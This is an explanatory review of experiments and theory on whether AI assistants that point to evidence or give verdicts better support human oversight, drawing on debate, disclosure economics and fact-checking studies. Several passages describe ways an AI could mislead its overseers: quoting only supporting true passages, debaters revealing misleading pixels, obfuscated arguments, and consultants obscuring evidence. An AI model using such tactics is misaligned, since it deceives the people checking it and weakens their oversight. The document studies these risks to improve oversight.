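# AI Assistants That Point to Evidence and AI Assistants That Give Verdicts: What Each Does to Human Oversight

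## The two kinds of help and how independent judgement is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what AI systems produce and stepping in when it is wrong. The *overseer* is the person who judges the output and is responsible for that judgement, such as a rater who marks a chatbot's statements true or false, or a programmer who reviews generated code. Overseers now often have help from a second AI system, which can either point them to something worth checking, such as a passage in a source or a suspect line of code, or give them the answer. Experiments can test which kind of help leaves people better able to catch an AI's mistakes, but the result depends a good deal on what the experimenters choose to measure.

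### One sentence to check

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a fact-checking task that has both kinds of help in it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters to decide whether single sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Their sample screen deals with a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The full display has five layers:

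- Search results: the queries the assistant ran, with the pages it found and a snippet from each.
- Selected quotes: three numbered passages. One puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, another puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg, and a US Department of Agriculture table gives 58.8 mg per 100 g.
- Reasoning: the sentence broken into two claims (strawberries contain vitamin C; the amount is a significant part of the daily need), each with a short explanation that cites the quotes.
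- A label: "Accurate", for each claim and for the whole sentence.
- A confidence figure: 95%. The assistant works through the sentence 50 times, and the figure is the share of valid runs that end in the majority label.

The quotes are *verified quotes*, meaning that software has matched them word for word against the source. This rules out invented quotations, but the source may still be unreliable or the passage irrelevant, as Jain and colleagues warned their raters.

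The explanation of the second claim uses the 40 mg and 58.8 mg figures but leaves out the range of 5 to 50 mg given in the quotes. At the bottom of that range, 100 g of strawberries supplies an eighth of what an adult needs in a day. The sentence may well be accurate anyway, but only a rater who reads the quotes would see a reason to question it, and a verdict of "Accurate, 95%" gives raters little reason to read them.

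Search results and quotes on their own are *evidence-pointing assistance*, which directs the overseer to material to check without stating a conclusion about the case. The label is *verdict-giving assistance*, which states a conclusion, with or without reasons and a confidence figure.

These are the ends of a range, and a lot of help falls between them. A *highlight* is a visual mark on part of a text, image or program, with no argument attached. It indicates only that the part matters. A *critique* is a written claim that a particular part of an output has a particular fault, so an overseer who accepts the critique has accepted part of the verdict. Quotes can also hint at an answer if the assistant picked them to support it. A rater who sees three passages about the vitamin C in strawberries can probably guess the label.

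A list of questions can suggest a verdict as well as point to evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 write research questions for people who were checking its answers. For a translation into Lojban, a constructed language, the top question asked for the exact meaning of one word, which points to evidence with almost no hint of a verdict. A question further down the list added that the AI seemed confident on the point.

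Many tools combine the two forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of software for head scans that highlights suspect regions and also gives a probability of bleeding.

AI safety researchers study two other arrangements, in which the overseer hears arguments. In *debate*, two experts (people or AI models) argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In *consultancy*, which researchers use as a comparison for debate, one expert argues for an assigned answer, whether it is right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

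### Why overseers need help, and how help misleads them

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output. If raters reward answers that merely look good, the system learns to produce those. Outputs are also getting longer and harder to check, and in some fields the system's knowledge exceeds the rater's.

The usual name for this problem is *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions from the literature. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Jain and colleagues prefer *amplified oversight*, because "scalable" can also mean able to handle many outputs, which is a separate problem.

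People want AI to extend their judgement where that judgement is weak, but they need good judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. Recchia and colleagues call this circularity a dependency trap.

The trap matters more because people often don't treat machine advice as just one more piece of information. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People commit errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid failed to flag. A wrong label on the strawberry sentence can lead to an error of commission, while a highlight on the wrong paragraph can lead to an error of omission, since the reader may skim everything the assistant left unmarked. Pointing can therefore cause errors too, and a study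 that counts only how often people follow bad advice will not detect them.

### A hundred items

In a made-up example, an assistant is right on 80 of 100 items and wrong on 20. A reviewer judges all 100 alone, then with the assistant's verdicts, and then with only the evidence the assistant found.

| | Unaided | Shown verdicts | Shown evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 items the AI gets right | 58 | 72 | 64 |
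| Correct on the 20 items the AI gets wrong | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct overall | 70 | 80 | 76 |

The reviewer's overall accuracy is higher when the AI gives verdicts, but the reviewer catches only 8 mistakes instead of 12. The reviewer's score with verdicts is 80, the same as the AI's score without a reviewer.

*Over-reliance* is doing worse with the assistant than without it on cases where the assistant's own conclusion is wrong, as in the fall from 12 to 8 here. *Under-reliance* is still judging wrongly on cases where the assistant's own conclusion is right, which happens in 8 of the 80 cases with verdicts and 16 with evidence. *Complementarity* is a human and an AI doing better together than either does alone. Neither form of help achieves it, since no result in the table is above 80. *Independent judgement* is the ability to reach a correct view that does not depend on the assistant's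 conclusion, and it shows mainly in the row of 20 cases.

Overall accuracy hides that row because it is a weighted average. Write *p* for the share of items the AI gets right, *q*₁ for the reviewer's accuracy on those items and *q*₀ for the reviewer's accuracy on the rest. Then

overall accuracy = *p* × *q*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *q*₀.

With verdicts, *q*₁ is 0.90 and *q*₀ is 0.40. With evidence, they are 0.80 and 0.60. If those rates hold steady, the two kinds of help give the same overall accuracy when the AI is right on two thirds of the items, and verdicts give higher accuracy above that point. When the AI is right on 95% of items, overall accuracy is 87.5% with verdicts and 79% with evidence, although the reviewer with verdicts still misses three in five of the AI's errors. As the AI improves, a loss in the reviewer's ability to correct it has less effect on overall accuracy.

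Something like this has happened with real raters. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, from factual questions to an AI agent's plans. They tested two forms of help, both closer to giving verdicts than to pointing to evidence. One offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other split the task into parts and usually filled in the answers for the rater to edit. Overall accuracy, based on the most common answer among three raters, changed little. It was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the candidates and 64.5% with the filled-in parts. But on the items that the underlying model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidates and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the filled-in parts.

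The comparison is observational, so it does not establish that the help caused the fall. "Wrong" means that the model's standalone answer to the item was wrong, and that answer may differ from the advice a given rater saw. Shi and colleagues had no evidence-only condition, so their data cannot show that pointing to evidence would have done better.

How much over-reliance a study finds depends on how it defines the term. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the usual definition, accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect. By that definition, the reviewer with verdicts over-relies on 12 of 20 items, but the same reviewer got 8 of those 20 wrong without help. Subtracting those 8 leaves 4 errors attributable to the verdicts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which covers the review of court rulings against people who never answered a claim, also compares assisted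 reviewers with unassisted ones. It found some over-reliance on most of the requirements the reviewers checked, but the gains from correct advice outweighed it.

### What the other measures catch

Many experiments record how often people agree with the AI's advice, or how often they switch to it after first answering alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and objected that neither measure shows whether people were right to agree. Researchers can address this by separating cases where the person's first answer was right from cases where the AI was right.

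Suppose that every item the made-up reviewer judges has two possible answers, and that the reviewer changes an answer only when it differs from the AI's. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, the reviewer gives a different answer from the AI on 34 items. The AI is right on 22 of these and the reviewer on the other 12. After seeing the verdicts, the reviewer switches to the AI's correct answer on 14 of the 22, which is a *relative AI reliance* of 64%. The reviewer keeps their own correct answer on 8 of the 12, which is a *relative self-reliance* of 67%.

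Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the same disagreements to separate two faults that the usual definition combines. A reviewer can follow the AI too often or too seldom, and can also follow it on the wrong items, which they call discrimination loss. The reviewer follows the AI on 18 of the 34 disagreements. If the AI had been right on all 18, the score would have been 88. An ideal reviewer, who could always tell which side was right, would follow the AI on 22 and score 92. Poor discrimination therefore accounts for 8 of the 12 points between 80 and 92, and following the AI too seldom accounts for the other 4. By this standard the reviewer under-relies on the AI, although the ordinary count shows over-reliance. Telling this reviewer to trust the AI less would be bad advice, because the reviewer needs a better way to tell right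 verdicts from wrong ones.

These measures require a person to give a first answer before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected one. But making people commit to an answer first is known to reduce over-reliance, so these experiments may understate how much people over-rely on advice at work when the verdict is on the screen from the start.

The measures also only work when there is advice to agree with, and evidence-pointing assistance displays none. Comparing the two forms of help therefore requires measuring accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues did this by sorting items according to the label their assistant had reached, including for raters who never saw it. They concede a weakness in the method, since evidence gathered on the way to a wrong label may still be good.

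The correlation between human and AI errors shows whether the overseer is still a separate check on the AI. It is 1 when the two always fail together and 0 when their failures are unrelated. In the made-up example, it is 0.11 when the overseer works unaided, 0.19 when the AI points to evidence and 0.50 when the AI gives verdicts. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between real unaided raters and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A person was therefore a more useful second opinion than another AI, at least when the person had not seen the AI's advice.

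Time is easier to record. In the DeepMind experiments every form of help made raters slower, and bare search results slowed them most.

It takes more effort to measure people's skill once the help is gone, because they have to work with the assistant for a while and then be tested without it. *Trusting the Tool* gives some reason to worry about the result. It cites work on people using language models in which fluent assistance was associated with a strong feeling of understanding and the least actual learning.

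### Which measure counts

That depends on what the overseer is there to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm: the overseer can detect errors, work with the system to perform better than either would alone, or take over when the system fails.

For detecting errors, the most important measure is accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, weighted by the harm a miss does. In the made-up example, the reviewer with verdicts lets 12 AI errors through and wrongly overrules 8 correct answers, while the reviewer with evidence lets 8 errors through and wrongly overrules 16 correct answers. Evidence is the better choice if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a wrongful overruling, which seems likely when the AI is judging an unsafe plan or a bleed in the brain and less likely when it is judging a strawberry. In a workplace nobody knows in advance which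 outputs are wrong, so the row of 20 is hard to observe. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests making some of the advice worse on purpose and seeing who follows it.

Overall accuracy is the right measure for joint performance, and for producing labels in bulk when all errors are about equally serious, provided the comparison includes the AI working alone. Recchia and colleagues insist on that comparison. In their first study, people reached 71% after talking to a model that scored 75% by itself, so they would have done better by deferring to it. Error correlation matters more when an organisation collects human and AI answers separately and then chooses between them, because choosing between two sources that fail on the same items gains nothing. Time is the deciding measure when there is more output than people can read, since reviewers can't catch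 errors in items they never open.

A reviewer's ability to take over from the assistant depends on their skill without it. The unaided column of the table measures that skill only for reviewers who have not yet worked with the assistant. A hospital whose scan-reading software fails needs the same figure for radiologists who have used the software every day for a year.

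## Theory: when checking a pointer is easier than judging a conclusion

The theoretical case for assistants that point to evidence starts from the fact that checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. A reviewer could read a 2,000-line program for a week and still not know whether it works. If an assistant supplies an input that makes the program crash, the reviewer can run the program on that input and learn within a minute that it doesn't work. The reviewer doesn't need to trust the assistant or be able to find the input alone.

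Computer scientists use P for questions that a computer can answer quickly, and NP for questions where it can quickly check evidence that the answer is "yes". They call that evidence a *witness*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compared P to tasks that people can do themselves and NP to tasks where people can only judge the result, such as a robot's backflip. For harder tasks, where an answer's flaws are too subtle for people to notice unaided, they wanted AI systems to point out the flaws.

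A witness can prove that a flaw exists, but not that there are none. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but no single input can prove that it has no bugs, because that would require it to succeed on every input. Similarly, an assistant can point to a contradiction in a report, but it has nothing to point to if the report is consistent.

An assistant that only points to possible faults still implies a verdict when it flags nothing. Suppose that one answer in five contains a fault and that the assistant never raises a false alarm. If it finds 70% of faults, an unflagged answer still has a 7% chance of being faulty. If it finds 30%, the chance is 15%. The overseer sees the same unflagged answer in both cases. A label reading "no fault found, 93% confident" would at least give the overseer an estimate to question.

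Pointing also fails when the overseer can't understand what the assistant points to. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which one AI claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729 and another replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. A reader who doesn't know the terms learns nothing from this exchange, so the AIs have to narrow the dispute to a step the reader can check. An assistant may also detect that an answer is probably wrong without being able to show where.

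Narrowing can let a weak judge test a very large claim. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose one AI says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. A second AI asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, so the second AI picks a wrong half and asks for it to be split again. After about 20 halvings they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test instead of a million tests. But the method works only if the second AI knows which half is wrong and has a reason to say so.

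### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two players see an image that the judge cannot see. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels, up to six in total (four in a harder version), and the judge decides from those pixels alone. Neither player can lie about a pixel, but the player arguing for the wrong digit can choose pixels that mislead. In OpenAI's illustration, that player reveals true pixels along the bottom curve of a 5 to make it look like a 6.

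The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The players were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations against the judge before each move.

| How the judge's pixels were chosen | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| By the players, with the liar free to change digit during the game | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| By the players, with the liar committed to one digit in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |

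The paper's abstract compares the bottom row with the top one, but the judge's task differs between them. The judge chooses among ten digits when it sees random pixels, but between only two once both players have named a digit. Comparing the middle row with the top one is fairer, because in both the judge must rank the right digit above all nine others. In that comparison, the contest raises accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four.

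Commitment probably accounts for part of the remaining gain, since a liar who has named a digit can no longer change the lie to fit the pixels already revealed. This is a point in favour of showing conclusions, because overseers can test evidence more easily when they know what it is supposed to prove.

Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and colleagues thought this restriction was the likely cause.

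Every game also had an honest player to answer the liar. Irving and colleagues report no games in which one player chose all the pixels, although that would be closer to using a single assistant. The judge in these games was not a person, but they also played an informal version with people, who argued in words over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could reveal one pixel each. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but left formal tests for later. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested in each setting.

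### When people bother to check

Evidence that is easy to check helps only if the overseer looks at it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people who accept an AI's wrong answer have often chosen to, though not always consciously. They weigh the effort of doing the task themselves or verifying the answer against accepting it, which takes no effort. This would explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. For instance, reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much work as reading the passage.

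In its simplest form, the reasoning is that a check is worth making only if

cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong answer.

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth at most 10 cents of effort. If the AI is wrong one time in fifty, a check is worth at most one cent. So as the AI improves, pointers have to take less effort to follow, or people will stop following them.

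Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path through the maze, either highlighted on the image or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake. The mazes measured 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

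The table gives the estimated difference in over-reliance, here meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestions. Positive numbers mean more over-reliance in the condition named first. The figures are on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
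| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Suggestion only, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written path, against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written path, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent, against bonus of 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The highlighted path clearly helped only in the hard mazes, where it saved people the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium mazes too, but they found no clear benefit there. People given the same information as a written path, which was tedious to follow, did no better than people given no path. As the account predicts, participants in the last study put a higher cash value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

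In a small exploratory test with 15 people, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. But the software has to detect the AI's mistake before it can colour the line, so this is much closer to giving a verdict than to pointing to evidence.

These results support the cost-benefit account. They show that a verdict does less damage when it comes with evidence that is easy to check. They don't show that pointers alone are better than verdicts, because every participant saw the AI's suggested exit. The maze is also an unusually favourable case, since a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. A wrong answer about a contract may come with a clause that supports it, while another clause forty pages away overrides that one.

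### True evidence can mislead

Suppose a document contains ten passages that bear on a claim, and the overseer starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, or odds of 1 to 1. Three of the passages each double the odds and the other seven each halve them, independently of one another. An overseer who reads all ten ends up with odds of 1 to 16, or about a 6% chance that the claim is true.

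An assistant that shows only the three supporting passages leaves the overseer at odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. All three could be verified quotes. The assistant may not intend to deceive, since it may have settled on an answer first and then searched for text to support it.

Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, so he shows the favourable data and keeps back the rest. A buyer who can tell that something is missing should assume the worst about it, and the salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

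The reasoning behind this is called *unravelling*. In a simple example, goods are graded from 1 to 10, and sellers can prove the grade but don't have to. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average grade, 5.5, so sellers with grades of 6 and above would gain by proving theirs. Silence would then suggest a grade between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would speak up too. This continues until only sellers with the worst grade have nothing to gain from disclosure. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) credits the classical result to Milgrom and to Sanford Grossman, who also published in 1981.

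The same scepticism works on the ten passages. An overseer who knows there are ten, and that the assistant selects passages to make the claim look true, can assume that the seven missing passages all count against it. Halving the odds of 8 to 1 once for each missing passage gives 1 to 16, which is the correct answer, even though the overseer has read only three passages.

Most overseers aren't in a position to do this. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling can fail when the receiver is unsure what the sender could have disclosed, and someone looking at three quotes seldom knows how many other passages exist. The assistant may also have evidence and pretend to have none, a case that *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces to work by Ronald Dye in 1985. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that a receiver with only a few possible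 actions can't adjust an action slightly in response to a slight change in belief, which may leave the sender free to hold things back. This applies to overseers who can only accept or reject an output.

An opposing informant can help make up for an overseer's limited knowledge or sophistication. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and what each informant wants may not need competition between informants. For a less capable decision-maker, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

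Even then, the opponent must be able to show all the evidence that matters. If each side may quote only three passages, the overseer sees three that double the odds and three that halve them, which brings the odds back to 1 to 1. The equal quota favours the weaker side, which has used all its evidence while the other side has four passages left. Only a full exchange brings the odds back to 1 to 16. A random choice of three passages would do better than the equal quota in most cases, since 82% of such choices contain more passages against the claim than for it.

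Full exchanges take a lot of work, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows when a few random checks can replace them. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose the claim is false, but an AI lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. At most half of the papers do, so at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly on the list. A random draw from the list has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these (1/6 divided by 2/3), and eleven draws will miss them all less than 5% of the time.

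If the AI instead lists 50 papers out of 99, one wrong entry would overturn the majority, and an opponent has to check all 50. Li and colleagues propose rules under which an AI loses the debate if its argument is this fragile. Without some restriction, a debater can win with an *obfuscated argument*, one it can produce quickly but its opponent can't efficiently refute.

### How many checks are enough

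Li and colleagues have one AI check another. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, a person does the checking and may make mistakes. The paper relies on two bounds:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly, so the chance of a mistake is at most 1 − *c*.

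A check is certain to expose a false claim only if the check covers the faulty part and the person does it properly. Whatever the AI says in reply, a false claim therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and *n* checks of the same kind with probability at most [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]ⁿ.

The paper's running example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. If someone points out that a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can compare the two entries and reject the schedule. Accepting a schedule takes far more work. Suppose it has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one. Checking one requirement at random misses the fault 99% of the time, so *q* is 0.99. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, they need more than 300 passed checks, over three times the number of requirements, to bring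 the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%.

More checks also make a correct schedule more likely to be rejected, because each one gives the organiser another chance to see a conflict that isn't there. If each check is 90% reliable, the chance of accepting a correct schedule after 20 checks is only guaranteed to be at least 12%, even if the AI answers every question perfectly. The true figure may be higher, since not every mistake leads to a rejection.

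An easy check can be more reliable than a thorough one when the person checking can make mistakes. In the paper's example of verifying a matrix multiplication, the person can either redo the whole calculation or run five quick randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. The example assumes a 6.2% chance of error in redoing the calculation, so a wrong product could get through up to 6.2% of the time. With the five tests, the limit is 3.3%. This advantage depends on how hard the full calculation is assumed to be. Halving the assumed mental load lowers the full calculation's limit to 3.4%.

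For pointers, *q* matters because the bound has to hold however the AI behaves. If the AI chose which parts of its own work the overseer checks, it could always choose sound ones, and passing those checks would prove nothing. The paper therefore reserves a fixed share of the checks for random draws from a complete list, which the overseer writes before the conversation starts, and uses the rest to follow up whatever looks suspicious. If half the checks in the schedule example are random, the number needed for the same guarantee roughly doubles. A pointer to a fault doesn't need this protection, because an overlap proves the schedule is faulty no matter who noticed it.

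Pointers also affect *c*. Putting the two schedule entries side by side makes a mistake less likely, but an AI can also give accurate answers in a form that is harder to check. In experiments the paper cites, judges listening to a single human consultant made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

No one has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough. The paper's simulations used a language model in place of the person and let it question another model freely, without the prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without revision 15% of the false first answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% of the true ones. On harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the false answers and 25% of the true ones. This may be because Haiku lacked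 the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

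## Experiments that show or hide parts of the same assistant's output

To compare pointing with giving verdicts, researchers can build one assistant and vary how much of its output people see. One group gets the quotes, another gets the label, and a third gets everything. Because the assistant is the same for every group, differences in people's accuracy should come from the display. Most experiments of this kind involve fact-checking, and the DeepMind study of Gemini's sentences tested the widest range of displays.

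### The sentences and the assistant

Jain and colleagues started with 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority view counted as the correct answer.

The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model that had learned from fact-checks written by people. To build a display like the one for the strawberry sentence, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web repeatedly for pages that supported or contradicted each one, picked the most relevant quotes, and explained and labelled each claim. It labelled the whole sentence "Accurate" only if every claim was accurate.

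The assistant ran 50 times on each sentence. A program discarded runs that misquoted a page, left a quote uncited or gave an explanation without a citation, which usually left about 33. The majority label among these became the assistant's verdict. A second model, trained on people's preferences between fact-checks, then picked one run with that label for raters to see. So even the raters who saw only quotes saw quotes that the assistant had used to argue for its verdict.

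The assistant alone labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The raters, paid study participants from the website Prolific, could search the web themselves. Without the assistant, they averaged 75.1%, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority view of several raters.

The assistant did much worse when its runs disagreed. On 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the runs reached the same label. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority of raters was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore gave these 280 sentences to people and kept the assistant's label for the other 1,638, which raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they scored, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

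The main comparison of displays covers only the 280 sentences, where a human check is most useful but the assistant's verdict is also least reliable.

### Ten versions of the screen

Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences while seeing different parts of the assistant's output. One group saw none of it. Another saw a one-turn debate, which was two complete fact-checks arguing for opposite labels. The table gives the percentage of ratings that were correct. Where the paper prints no percentage, the table gives the direction of any statistically significant change from the unaided group.

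| What raters saw | Assistant's label right | Assistant's label wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotes and reasoning (two groups, one with a confidence figure) | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Label only | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
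| Label and confidence figure | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
| Quotes, reasoning and labels | 86% | Lower (about 45%) | 69.8% |
| Quotes, reasoning, labels and confidence figure | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
| Two opposing fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The paper gives two figures for unaided accuracy, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. Only 67.3% is consistent with the 71.3% and 61.5% in the first row. The 45% figure does not appear in the paper but follows from the 86% and the overall 69.8%.

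Search results with selected quotes were the only display that clearly raised raters' overall accuracy. They helped when the assistant's label was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Search results without the quotes made little difference, so selecting the quotes seems to be what helped.

Adding the reasoning and labels produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Raters who saw them did about 15 points better than unaided raters when the assistant was right and about 16 points worse when it was wrong. Unaided raters caught most of the assistant's errors, while raters who saw the reasoning and labels missed most of them.

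When the label was wrong, raters who saw it still did worse than unaided raters, even though they could see from the confidence figure that the assistant was close to guessing. The figure was always between 50% and 62% on the 280 sentences.

### How firm these results are

The harm from the fuller displays is better established than the benefit from quotes. The overall gain from quotes has a p-value of 0.023, meaning that if quotes made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unaided group, and more comparisons make it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, giving about 0.006. The losses from reasoning and labels meet this stricter threshold, with p-values below 0.001, but the overall gain from quotes and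 the gain when the label was right (p = 0.009) do not.

Quotes also didn't clearly beat the fuller displays on overall accuracy, since the difference between 73.3% and 69.8% could be chance. Quotes did beat a label with a confidence figure, and beat the debate display by more.

The evidence that the bare label is harmless is weaker than the table suggests. The paper reports no significant over-reliance when raters saw the label alone, but that display was one of three whose estimated effects ranged from −0.172 to −0.343 on the statistical model's scale. The label with a confidence figure was counted as harmful, with an effect of −0.356. If the effect of the label alone was near −0.343, the two displays were almost equally harmful, so the result doesn't show that bare verdicts are safe.

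The study also can't show whether raters resist misleading evidence. Jain and colleagues graded only the final labels, and a wrong label can come with good quotes, so researchers would have to grade the quotes to find out.

The result also doesn't apply to all 1,918 sentences. Where the assistant was more confident, some other displays did better than quotes. That makes sense, because the assistant was right on about 92% of the sentences outside the group of 280, so people who followed its label would usually be right. On the full set, people with assistance did better than people without it, but no better than the assistant alone. Jain and colleagues also tried varying the display with the assistant's confidence, which brought no further gain.

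### Practice and pay

The advantage of quotes disappeared as the raters gained experience. Jain and colleagues ran a third wave of experiments with the same pool of people, many of whom had by then practised on this task and other teams' fact-checking tasks. This time people could take part in more than one condition, and each condition had about 471 participants.

On the 280 sentences, unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above the earlier raters' accuracy with quotes. Quotes no longer made a clear difference. The full display, with reasoning, labels and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The same display without the confidence figure had no clear effect on accuracy.

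One explanation is that practised raters had become good at finding evidence themselves, so the assistant's quotes saved them less work. They were also more accurate on their own, so following a poor label could reduce their accuracy more. But the waves took place at different times and not all the raters returned, so some of the improvement could be due to which raters came back.

Practice may also explain most of the gain in the paper's best result. Between the second and third waves, Jain and colleagues collected extra ratings with quotes. Using the majority of those ratings for the 280 sentences and the assistant's labels for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% using unaided ratings. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, while people from all the earlier experiments could take part when the extra ratings were collected. In the third wave, where both groups had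 practice, accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make people check more carefully. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the assistant had mislabelled, unaided raters got 67.1% right with the bonus and about 61% without it. Quotes still did no detectable harm, but their overall advantage shrank to 3.5 points (72.4% against 68.9%), a difference that could be due to chance.

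The bonus did not reduce over-reliance among raters who saw reasoning and labels. This does not fit easily with the cost-benefit account, which predicts that people will check more when they have more to lose from a mistake. But checking a path through a maze gives a definite answer, while a rater can spend ten minutes reading about a historical claim and still be unsure. An argument that looks well sourced may persuade even a rater who is trying to resist it.

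### Passages against explanations

An earlier experiment found much the same trade-off with a weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool each other. The assistant, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly after reading ten paragraphs a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia.

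There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims, and the second also saw the ten paragraphs. The third saw ChatGPT's explanation, which included its verdict, and the fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. The fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
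|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

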